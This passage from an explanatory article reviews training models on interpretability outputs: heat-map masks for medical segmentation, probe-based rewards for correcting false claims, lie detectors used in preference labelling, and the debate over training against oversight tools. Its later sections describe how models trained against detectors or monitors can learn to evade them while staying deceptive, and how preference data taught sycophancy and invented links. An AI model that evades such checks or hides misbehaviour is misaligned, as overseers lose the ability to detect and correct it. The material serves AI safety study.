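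In all these cases, the flaw passed through features, not heat maps. But GALS, which guides a student with CLIP's heat maps, used the same ResNet50 version of CLIP in some experiments. A model that responds strongly to text may also highlight a caption when prompted for a bird, though Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Heat-map labels are especially attractive in medicine because outlining a lesion takes a specialist's time. According to *Hide-and-Seek Attribution* (Atad, Marka and colleagues, 2025), most medical methods that learn to segment from image-level labels rely on refined class activation maps, as the pipelines for photographs do.

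In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven common heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School reported the result under the title *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. The radiologists' outlines of ten findings are now a public test set, CheXlocalize.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) used these outlines to test newer classifiers. It reports the hit rate, how often the hottest point of a map falls inside the outlined area. Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM are variants of CAM, and the radiologist's scores come from Saporta and colleagues.

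| Finding | Radiologist | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 55.9% | 42.4% | 41.4% | 37.6% | 39.5% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 87.0% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 97.2% | 37.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 26.9% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 51.0% | 51.6% | 40.1% | 43.3% | 48.2% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 76.9% | 65.0% | 47.1% | 51.8% | 60.1% |
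| Enlarged heart region | 95.7% | 39.2% | 34.9% | 32.2% | 32.0% |
| Lung lesion | 85.0% | 21.6% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 71.8% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 20.7% | 37.2% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 9.7% | 79.4% |
| Tubes and other devices | 93.3% | 27.2% | 22.5% | 13.0% | 66.8% |
| Average | 81.4% | 37.6% | 32.5% | 30.3% | 48.5% |

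Grad-CAM matched the radiologist on consolidation but missed most enlarged hearts. The figures for lesions and pneumothorax are based on few cases, and Grad-CAM's true rate for pneumothorax could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

MedicalPatchNet helps to separate the classifier's errors from those of the heat-map method. It cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Its map therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed, yet about half the time its hottest point still fell outside the area a radiologist had outlined. Large patches explain some of these misses. Others probably arise because a classifier doesn't need everything a radiologist outlines and may, for example, detect an enlarged heart from its edges alone.

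In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, the classifier wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four methods highlighted a shortcut, the chest tube that doctors use to drain air from around the lung. As with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, a mask made from these maps would have labelled the tube as the disease. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde and colleagues, 2025) uses interpretability tools to find and reduce such shortcuts in models for four medical datasets.

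Other recent comparisons range from far worse to far better:

- In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core.
- In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of 912 lung scans reached a mean IoU of 0.72 against radiologists' masks, and the hottest point fell on the lesion 91% of the time.
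- In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 maps of correctly classified chest X-rays. They found that 95 at least partly matched the expected abnormality, but that 9 showed attention to an artefact.

The results depend on the disease, the type of scan and the classifier, so a good score on lung tumours doesn't show that maps of pneumothorax are safe to use as labels. The *PulmoX-Net* figures mean that at least four maps highlighted both the abnormality and an artefact. A reviewer who only checked whether a map covered the disease could have approved all four. *PulmoX-Net* warns against treating the maps as lesion outlines.

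### Segmenters that train on the maps

In *CheXseg*, Gadgil, Endo and colleagues (2021) tested a medical segmenter trained on such maps. They trained a classifier on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and computed Grad-CAM maps for the same ten findings. To turn the maps into masks, they either applied a cut-off to each map or used IRNet, a network that spreads the map's high values to similar neighbouring pixels and stops at likely boundaries. They don't describe radiologists checking these masks. Radiologists did make the test masks, which covered 500 other X-rays.

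| Training masks | mIoU with a cut-off | mIoU with IRNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from heat maps | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 from heat maps | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 20,000 from heat maps | 0.142 | 0.156 |
| Radiologists' masks only | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Radiologists' masks and 100 from heat maps | 0.270 | 0.267 |

With a simple cut-off, using 200 times as many heat-map masks raised the score by only 0.013. About 150 masks from radiologists gave a much higher score than 20,000 from heat maps. The extra heat-map masks should have helped more if their errors were mostly random, so the result suggests that many of the errors were systematic. Even radiologists disagree about these outlines, though. Judging from Gadgil and colleagues' figures, a radiologist scored only about 0.36 on the same test.

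Heat maps were more useful as a supplement to the radiologists' masks. The best segmenter was trained on a set in which 90% of the examples came from the masks and 10% from heat maps. Its scores rose most on findings such as pleural effusion, from 0.214 to 0.272, and pneumothorax, from 0.017 to 0.077. The pneumothorax scores are too low for any of these segmenters to be useful for that finding.

The low scores also don't show what the segmenters marked instead. Gadgil and colleagues' classifier learned from the same collection as the classifier that highlighted a chest tube, so its pneumothorax masks may have included tubes too. Because the radiologists also outlined tubes and other devices, one could test this by measuring how much of the area that a segmenter marks as pneumothorax lies on a device, and comparing a segmenter trained on heat maps with one trained on radiologists' masks. A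 higher share for the segmenter trained on heat maps would be evidence that it inherited the shortcut.

Such a test should use segmenters that start from random weights. The segmenters in the table started from the weights of a CheXpert classifier, so they could have inherited the shortcut from it.

An error in a heat map can help a doctor but harm a model trained on it. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* (2021) used rough localizations from classifiers to help train segmenters. One heat map correctly highlighted disease in the right lung but also marked a few spots in the left lung. The paper presents the extra spots as useful because they would prompt a radiologist to look again and perhaps catch something missed. But a segmenter trained with those spots as labels learns to mark healthy tissue, whereas a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm.

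Cleaning a mask can make its errors less obvious, as SAM's neat outlines can. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a pipeline for brain lesions that applies a cut-off to activation maps, fills holes, closes gaps and removes isolated specks, then trains a segmentation network on the cleaned masks. If hole filling would assign a pixel to two types of lesion, the pipeline assigns it to the smaller one. This rule could also add a consistent error of its own by enlarging small lesions and shrinking larger ones.

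### Testing each region before using it

Atad and colleagues try to remove false regions by checking each one against the classifier. Their system looks for cancer in vertebrae on CT scans, using only labels of "healthy" or "malignant". A generative model makes a healthy-looking version of the vertebra, and every area that differs from the original becomes a candidate lesion. The system then restores one candidate $M$ at a time while the others stay hidden. If $c$ is the classifier's probability of cancer, the candidate's score is

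$$\Delta(M) = \frac{c(M\text{ restored}) - c(\text{healthy version})}{c(\text{original}) - c(\text{healthy version})}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the original scores 0.9, the healthy version 0.1 and the version with only $M$ restored 0.7. Then $\Delta(M)$ is 0.75, and the system keeps $M$ because its score is at least 0.5.

Two radiologists independently outlined the lesions in 94 test vertebrae, and the first radiologist's outlines served as the ground truth. The table gives the average Dice coefficient for lesions that both outlines included.

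| Compared with the first radiologist | Bone-forming lesions | Bone-destroying lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best simpler method (a brightness threshold) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Atad and colleagues' system | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Second radiologist | 0.81 | 0.51 |

A plain brightness threshold outlined lesions better than any of the four CAM methods tested, and checking whether the classifier relied on each region improved considerably on the threshold. But a harmless change would also pass this check if the classifier had mistaken it for cancer. The vertebrae used for evaluation came from just 17 patients and all contained cancer, so the scores don't show how often the system would mark a lesion in a healthy vertebra.

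Disagreement between the radiologists limits what any audit of such masks can detect. For bone-destroying lesions, the second radiologist missed 25% of the first one's lesions and marked 45% more that the first had not. A segmenter could therefore inherit a fairly large error and still score within the range of ordinary disagreement. Checking for a particular error, such as marks on chest tubes, would be more sensitive than comparing overall scores.

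### Records of who made the labels

Kauffmann and colleagues knew where each X-ray came from, so they could see that the COVID-19 classifier failed on one collection despite its overall accuracy of 88.6%. BiLRP revealed the reliance on text without information about the source, but someone still had to look at the explanations. Masks need a similar record of whether a person drew them, a person corrected them, or a model produced them.

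The medical studies are fairly open about where their labels came from. Gadgil and colleagues state that software extracted CheXpert's image labels from written radiology reports. Wienholt and colleagues report using the same X-rays with labels from a different tool, VisualCheXpert, so the name of a dataset alone doesn't identify the labels a model learned from. *Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images* (2026) states that four radiologists marked its 100 test images and that the model never had access to those marks. The term "weakly supervised" is less reliable, because, as Atad and colleagues point out, some methods described this way still rely on masks that people corrected by hand.

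There are few documented cases of laundering. None of these medical studies found a shortcut in a segmenter and traced it back to the heat maps it learned from, and there is little documentation of public datasets whose masks came from heat maps. The problem may be rare, or nobody may have looked for it, since an auditor would need the original classifier, its heat maps, the finished masks and the segmenter trained on them, and published studies seldom provide all four.

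*IHRAS* (2025) shows how a label's origin could be lost by accident. The system writes chest X-ray reports. It computes a Grad-CAM map for a diagnosis, uses a second network to name the highlighted anatomical region, and passes the result to a language model. If the map highlighted a chest tube over the left lung, the report could name the left lung as the affected area, and a reader couldn't tell that the classifier had relied on the tube. IHRAS doesn't train another model on these reports. But CheXpert's labels came from written reports, so a future dataset built the same way could turn such a sentence into a training label unless the archive marked machine-written reports.

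## Experiments that reward language models with their internal features

Saved masks stay fixed during training, but a reward depends on what the language model writes. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, so if the probe that gives the score mistakenly rates a rare kind of text highly, the model can learn to write that kind of text often.

### Rewarding a model for correcting its own claims

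Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, to deal with its own false claims. The preparation and training went as follows:

1. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions on law, medicine, history and other subjects.
2. A grader, Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up on the web twice. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported. For the rest, it found too little evidence or the two checks disagreed.
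3. Gemma saw each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims again, with a note that a grader had flagged it, and chose to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemini then graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.
4. The team trained four probes to predict Gemini's labels from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma. One finds the claims in a text, one predicts whether a claim is false, and the other two predict whether a correction or a retraction succeeds.
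5. In reinforcement learning, another copy of Gemma, called the policy, wrote new answers. The frozen copy read them, and the probes flagged claims that they rated at least 70% likely to be false. The policy wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the probes for corrections and retractions scored them.

If $p$ is a probe's estimate that a response succeeds, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\;\mathrm{clip}(p-\lambda)$$

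where "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. The frozen Gemma also checks the text by answering questions about it. Illegible responses get −0.2 and vague ones get nothing. Corrections that aren't specific enough get at most 0.65.

Because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, the term $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. After 60 training steps, the policy correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed fewer than 3%. By the final step, step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

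### The parts of the 58% reduction

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but the trained policy alone reduced them by only 10%. The rest came from running the probes while the policy wrote and inserting its corrections and retractions into the text. For each flagged claim, the policy wrote 32 responses and the probes helped choose one. Averages over three runs show how the figure adds up:

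| | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Policy with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, counting resolved claims as no longer false | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest part, 35 points, is an indirect effect. Once an answer contains a correction, the policy makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. The last 13 points come from claims that the policy made and then fixed or withdrew.

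Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't require training with a reward. The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted, made 31% fewer false claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions raised the reduction to 39% in a single run. Training with the reward added about 27 points to the reduction the probes achieved with the original model.

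Without inserted corrections, the policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, nearly the same as the original model's 63.6, so it didn't improve by saying less. The number fell to about 59 when corrections were inserted. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed. But about 3% of the answers with inserted corrections went badly wrong. In one, the policy correctly fixed a detail of a court case but later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

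Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost \$344,064 in web-search fees alone:

$$32{,}768 \text{ responses} \times 300 \text{ steps} \times \$0.035 = \$344{,}064$$

The probes needed \$3,818 of computing time, about a ninetieth as much. This excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini handled about a million requests to check claims and 660,000 to grade responses, which would cost roughly \$58,000 at the same price. Including that cost, the saving for a first run is closer to sixfold, but later runs can reuse the probes.

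### Where an error can enter

If Gemini mislabels some kind of true claim as false, the probes learn to flag it and the policy learns to withdraw it. Gemini also produced the final scores, using the same prompts, so each of these withdrawals would count as an improvement. In the thousand-pixel example, likewise, a student scored best against its labels by copying their errors. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand using their own web searches, so a very common error is unlikely, but they could have missed one confined to a narrow subject.

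The probes also make mistakes. When the policy wrote with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. They also wrongly flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. The original Gemma stood by 37% of these true claims, but the policy learned during training to treat a flag as proof that it was wrong. It stood by only 5% after 60 steps and almost none by the end.

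This happens because the reward gives nothing for keeping a claim, while any clear correction or retraction earns something. The two reward probes were also trained only on responses to claims that Gemini considered false, so they had no examples of a mistaken correction. Training measurably made the model more dependent on a probe's errors, although the reward's design contributed as much as the probe did. The 58% figure already counts each altered true claim as a new error. One remedy would be to include true claims in training and reward the policy for keeping them.

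The probes can only use information in the frozen Gemma's activations, whereas Gemini could look a claim up. If Gemma learned a false date from many web pages, its activations may look the same as they would for a true one. Some of the 44% of false claims that the probes missed are probably of this kind, and more training on the same reward would not teach the policy to correct them.

Gemma's activations were more informative than its written ratings. When the original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, selecting a response with the probes resolved the error 34% of the time, compared with 22% when selecting by Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, the team used such ratings as the reward, and the policy made more false claims than before. The team attributed this to Gemma's poor judgement of its own text, which a policy trained on its ratings cannot correct.

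### Why the probes read a frozen model

Let $y$ be the text, $h_0$ the frozen model's activations, $h_\theta$ the activations of the policy with weights $\theta$, and $q$ the probe. The team could have computed the reward in two ways:

$$r_{\text{frozen}} = q\big(h_0(y)\big), \qquad r_{\text{policy}} = q\big(h_\theta(y)\big)$$

With the frozen model, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy can only raise its score by writing something different. If the probe were applied to the policy's own activations, training could also raise the score by changing those activations, without making the text more accurate. Similarly, training can improve an image classifier's heat maps without changing its decisions.

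Even with a frozen model, the policy can learn to write text that the probe scores too highly, as it can with any imperfect judge. But people can check that text against the facts, whereas they would have no direct way to notice that an activation had lost its former meaning.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes still worked on the policy after training. The two probes that detect false claims caught 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the policy's. The team then used the reward probes to choose among 32 responses, with the probes reading either the frozen model or the policy. Whichever model the probes read, the chosen response fixed 23% of the correctly flagged claims and properly withdrew 32% to 33% of them.

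These results are reassuring, but they may be weak evidence about longer training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run with models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The models' activations were almost identical to those of their starting points, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and a probe's accuracy barely changed. Such a small change is a weak test of the probe. The next-word predictions of Gemma's policy also stayed close to the original model's, partly because training penalised drift. Repeating the check after a run that changed the model much more would give better evidence.

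### When a more accurate probe trains a worse model

The probe can read the activations of a model other than the policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Each question had a list of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether sample answers met each criterion, and a linear probe learned to predict these judgements from the activations of a frozen model.

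The team repeated the experiment with probes on frozen models of four sizes. The untrained policy met 0.232 of the criteria, weighted by importance.

| Model that the probe reads | Agreement with GPT-4o (average F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

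The most accurate probe produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same high score. They trained the policy with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group scores about 0.98, the policy has little to learn from. Accuracy on stored examples is therefore not a sufficient basis for choosing a probe as a reward.

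The probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also beat an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with that judge scored 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long as with the probe.

GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final scores, so its errors could again be counted as improvements. Two checks make this less worrying than in the Gemma experiment. Members of the team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them and preferred the trained policy's answer in 72, while GPT-4o preferred it in 80. The policy's accuracy also rose from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers that don't depend on a judge.

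The policy's own writing may still differ from the text a probe was trained on. When Xie and colleagues tested the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on answers from two other language models, its average F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A policy's answers also move away from the probe's training text as the policy trains, though they may differ from it less than the other two models' answers did.

### A lie detector that helps people label data

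Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to help with labelling instead of scoring the model's text directly. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a true answer, and an answer that contradicts the facts. They trained the probe, a linear lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, on 5% of the examples.

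Simulated raters then chose between the two answers in each of the remaining pairs. They valued a true answer at 1, a lie that the detector caught at −1, and a lie that it missed at 2. These numbers represent hurried raters who like a pleasing lie unless an alarm makes them look more closely. If $R_t$ and $R_d$ are the values of the true and the deceptive answer, the chance of choosing the true one is

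$$P(\text{truth}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}$$

The raters chose the truth only 27% of the time when the detector missed the lie, but nearly always when the detector caught it. The labels favour the truth on average once the detector catches more than about 40% of lies.

After training, GPT-4o checked the model's answers to new questions against the facts, so the final measure of honesty did not depend on the detector. The models became honest under these conditions:

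- The detector caught most lies. With a detector that caught 95%, a model trained by GRPO lied in 8% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.
- The model learned from stored answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each stored pair relative to the rejected one, and the model writes nothing new during training. With DPO and realistic detectors, models lied less than 25% of the time.
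- Training kept the model close to an honest starting point. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as the penalty for drifting away grew stronger. The penalty mattered less with a detector that caught about 90%.

Outside these conditions, such training can teach a model to pass the detector without becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave therefore also recommend a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

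The DPO result is consistent with majority voting in the theory of label noise. A model trained only on stored pairs seems to learn the raters' average preference, which favours the truth as long as the detector is reasonably good.

The detector's detection rate rose from about 68% to 91% when it was allowed to flag one true answer in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Since a careful rater has to review every alarm, a developer might be tempted to save money by choosing the setting with fewer false alarms, which would let many more lies through.

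The detection rates come from favourable conditions. The detector was trained on the same kind of examples that it later classified, and every lie contradicted facts in the prompt. Llama had also received earlier honesty training. A detector that catches 90% of these lies may catch far fewer when a model misstates facts that are not in its prompt.

### Finding and removing what preference data teaches

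A team can also use a model's features to inspect preference data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied this to Dolci, an open dataset of prompts with a preferred and a rejected response to each. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the responses and grouped its features into clusters that tend to fire together, such as features for refusals. They then sorted the examples into groups with similar content. Let $u$ be how much more a cluster appears in the preferred response of an example than in the rejected one. The lesson specific to a group is its average $u$ minus the average for all other examples:

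$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{group}} - \bar u_{\text{rest}}$$

For example, suppose refusal features are equally common in preferred and rejected responses overall, but for dangerous requests they are less common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. Then $\Delta$ is negative for those requests, and training on the data probably makes the model more likely to comply with them.

Bhalla and colleagues found that after DPO on Dolci, models complied with harmful requests more often. The predicted changes across feature clusters closely matched the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A version that looked for learned behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt was less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$) but found stranger ones. Models learned to flatter people who proposed speculative physics, and to add web links, nearly all invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

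To prevent a model from learning such a lesson, the team tried four methods. They filtered the data, added a vector to the model's activations during training, wrote a prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour so that the model would attribute it to the prompt, and changed the reward. The last of these, reward shaping, subtracts a feature's score $s$ from the reward $r$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

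The ideal result of preference training multiplies a response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If bold text receives an unintended reward of 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of bold text by $e$, or about 2.7. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward cancels this effect. Subtracting 0.2 multiplies the original odds by about 0.37, so the model uses less bold text than it did before training. Filtering can't cause this reversal because it can at most remove the unintended lesson.

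The researchers altered 5% of the training examples to teach Llama-3.1-8B habits such as bringing up goblins, being overconfident or avoiding conflict. All four methods worked well at reducing these habits, although filtering individual tokens was less effective against broad traits that aren't tied to particular words.

Ordinary data produced more side effects. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of five formatting habits, such as bold text, emoji or tables, the other four usually declined too. A linear probe for bold text seemed to respond to elaborate formatting in general, so using it in training penalised all elaborate formatting. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more specific but removed less of the target habit, perhaps because the autoencoder split "bold" into several features and the team used only some of them.

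In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Training models while using a refusal vector to steer their activations towards refusal on the preferred responses reduced that vector's later influence on them. Recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only part of its effect. Steering the rejected responses instead kept the vector more usable, possibly because training no longer pushed the model to counteract it. Both results concern one way of using one vector, but they show that training with an interpretability tool can weaken that tool.

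The methods had little effect on the narrower learned behaviours. The best method for each of four behaviours reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. General sycophancy barely changed. Stronger reward shaping only brought it back to its level before preference training, and very strong shaping reduced accuracy on other tasks. The model had been sycophantic before DPO, and Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy. Making the model playful was much easier, though accuracy on other tasks fell steadily as playfulness increased.

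### Filtering and steering without a reward

A filter acts before training starts, so it gives the model no score to optimise. Rathi and Radford's filter for medical text works this way. Bhalla and colleagues found that removing individual tokens also suited formatting habits, which appear in short, recognisable passages.

Removing examples of a behaviour from the training data can fail to prevent it. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The data for an earlier stage of training contained many more similar examples. The researchers suspect that the model already had this tendency and that related examples in the remaining preference data strengthened it.

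Preventative steering leaves the data alone and adds a persona vector to the model's activations during training. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations in two sets of responses, those that show a trait and those that don't:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced these vectors in 2025. In preventative steering, each activation $h$ becomes $h + c\,v$ while the model trains on data that would teach the trait, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. The vector already supplies some of the trait, so the weights learn less of it. If fitting the data requires sycophancy at a strength of 10 and the vector supplies 7, the weights have to learn only 3, which is all that remains once the vector is removed.

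In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models with data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the models' scores for the trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy scores were 28%, 60% and 76%, so the method reduced sycophancy but did not prevent it.

The vectors also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, which nobody had asked them to do. The effect was largest with the hallucination vector. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering, using the attacks in a benchmark called HarmBench:

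| Model | Hallucination score, strongest steering | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

On Llama, the vector hardly reduced hallucination but made the model much safer. The hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score on one safety benchmark improved, the HarmBench score was unchanged, and on a third benchmark the model answered 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Scores for general knowledge and coherence stayed nearly constant throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in safety.

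Each of these figures comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues also did not try steering with a random vector of the same length, which would help show whether refusals changed because of what the hallucination vector represents or because steering disturbed the activations during training.

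## The argument over training on the tools used for oversight

AI developers also hope to use interpretability to find out whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they didn't intend. A model may behave well in every test because its goals are sound or because it has learned what testers want to see, and a reading of its activations might show which. The experiments with feature rewards and lie detectors suggest that training on such readings can also improve a model, at least under some conditions. The dispute is over whether developers who train on the readings can still trust them afterwards.

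### Why a check should stay out of training

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A check on a model is informative only if nobody selected the model for passing it.
2. Training on a check selects for passing it.
3. So a check loses its value when a developer trains on it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in March 2025. If an AI produces an output X by a method M, and people use a technique T to analyse M, they should train only on X. He called training on T "the most forbidden technique", because it teaches the AI to defeat T and so removes the means of noticing misbehaviour. The phrase has become shorthand for the dispute, as in the title of a July 2026 post, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*.

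Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument in 2022, but he said that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes both writers and calls the argument "100% right", then defends an exception to it. Yudkowsky didn't specify how much of each kind of thought a given method produces, and many of the replies are about that ratio.

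### What a pass implies before and after selection

Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate models, 200 of which are bad, meaning they would act against their developers' wishes if they could get away with it. A detector flags 90% of the bad models and 5% of the good ones, or 180 bad models and 40 good ones. Of the 780 models that pass, 20 are bad, so passing lowers the chance that a model is bad from 20% to 2.6%.

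Now suppose the developers train every flagged model until it passes. Assume that good models stay good, that a share $s$ of the flagged bad models become good, and that the rest learn to pass while staying bad. All 1,000 models then pass, and the share of bad ones is

$$\frac{200-180s}{1000}$$

| What developers do with flagged models | Models that pass | Bad models among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
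| Discard them | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Train them, and all the bad ones become good | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Train them, and half of the bad ones become good | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| Train them, and none of the bad ones become good | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

After training, developers can't use a pass to tell whether a particular model is bad, because every model passes. This is true even if training repaired all the flagged models. The developers see 1,000 passes whether 2% or 20% of their models are bad. Training would have to repair about 97% of the flagged bad models to match the result of discarding them.

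Still, training on the detector didn't create any bad models in this example. If the training repaired half of the bad models the detector flagged, the number of bad models fell from 200 to 110. A developer who can't discard 220 models might accept that result, even though, as the objection shows, they would give up the ability to tell how well the training worked.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, summarises a similar calculation by Matt MacDermott. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers.) In MacDermott's example, 90% of the available training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test judges 90% of models correctly. Developers who discard each model that fails and try another idea end up with an aligned model half the time. If they instead train models to pass the test, and models can easily get around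 it, the chance of getting an aligned model stays at 10%.

Discarding works this well only if the attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that a company has one training recipe, with an 80% chance that it always produces good models and a 20% chance that it always produces bad ones. With the first detector, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 2.6% chance of being bad. If the first model failed and the second passed, that chance is

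$$\frac{0.2\times0.9\times0.1}{0.2\times0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.05\times0.95}\approx 32\%$$

After two failures and a pass, it is about 90%. A company that keeps trying until something passes will deploy a bad model 20% of the time, the same as if it had no detector. Real attempts probably fall between these extremes. A developer can therefore make a check less informative without putting it in the loss, and anyone who relies on a pass needs to know how many earlier models failed.

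### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026 the argument turned to Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability throughout training. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training and try again. Goodfire wants instead to see what each example would teach a model and choose which parts the model learns.

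It illustrates this with text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on such text would teach both habits. To separate them, Goodfire compares the gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If $h_t$ is the model's activation at token $t$, $L$ the loss, $d_k$ the direction of feature $k$ and $a_k(t)$ how strongly that feature fires, the score for a text of $n$ tokens is

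$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_k(t)\; d_k^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

A score far from zero means training on the text would strongly affect the feature. In the example, high-scoring features include arithmetic and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". If a user asks the model to stop talking like a pirate, the system can match the request to the feature descriptions and leave the pirate talk out of the update.

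Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails. Training still rewards the model for predicting the pirate talk in the text, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire reports that other ways of changing the gradient have kept working in its experiments so far, and describes them as following the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients).

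This differs from rewarding a model for a low reading, since the tool only selects among lessons already in the data. But the selection depends on accurate feature descriptions. If part of the pirate habit depends on unlabelled or mislabelled features, the model can still learn that part, and the labelled features will understate the habit.

A commenter on a post by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, summed up critics' complaint as a fear that Goodfire would help frontier AI companies train on model internals for money. Nanda doubted this, partly because there are only about five possible customers and any of them could develop the method itself. Goodfire writes that solutions would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

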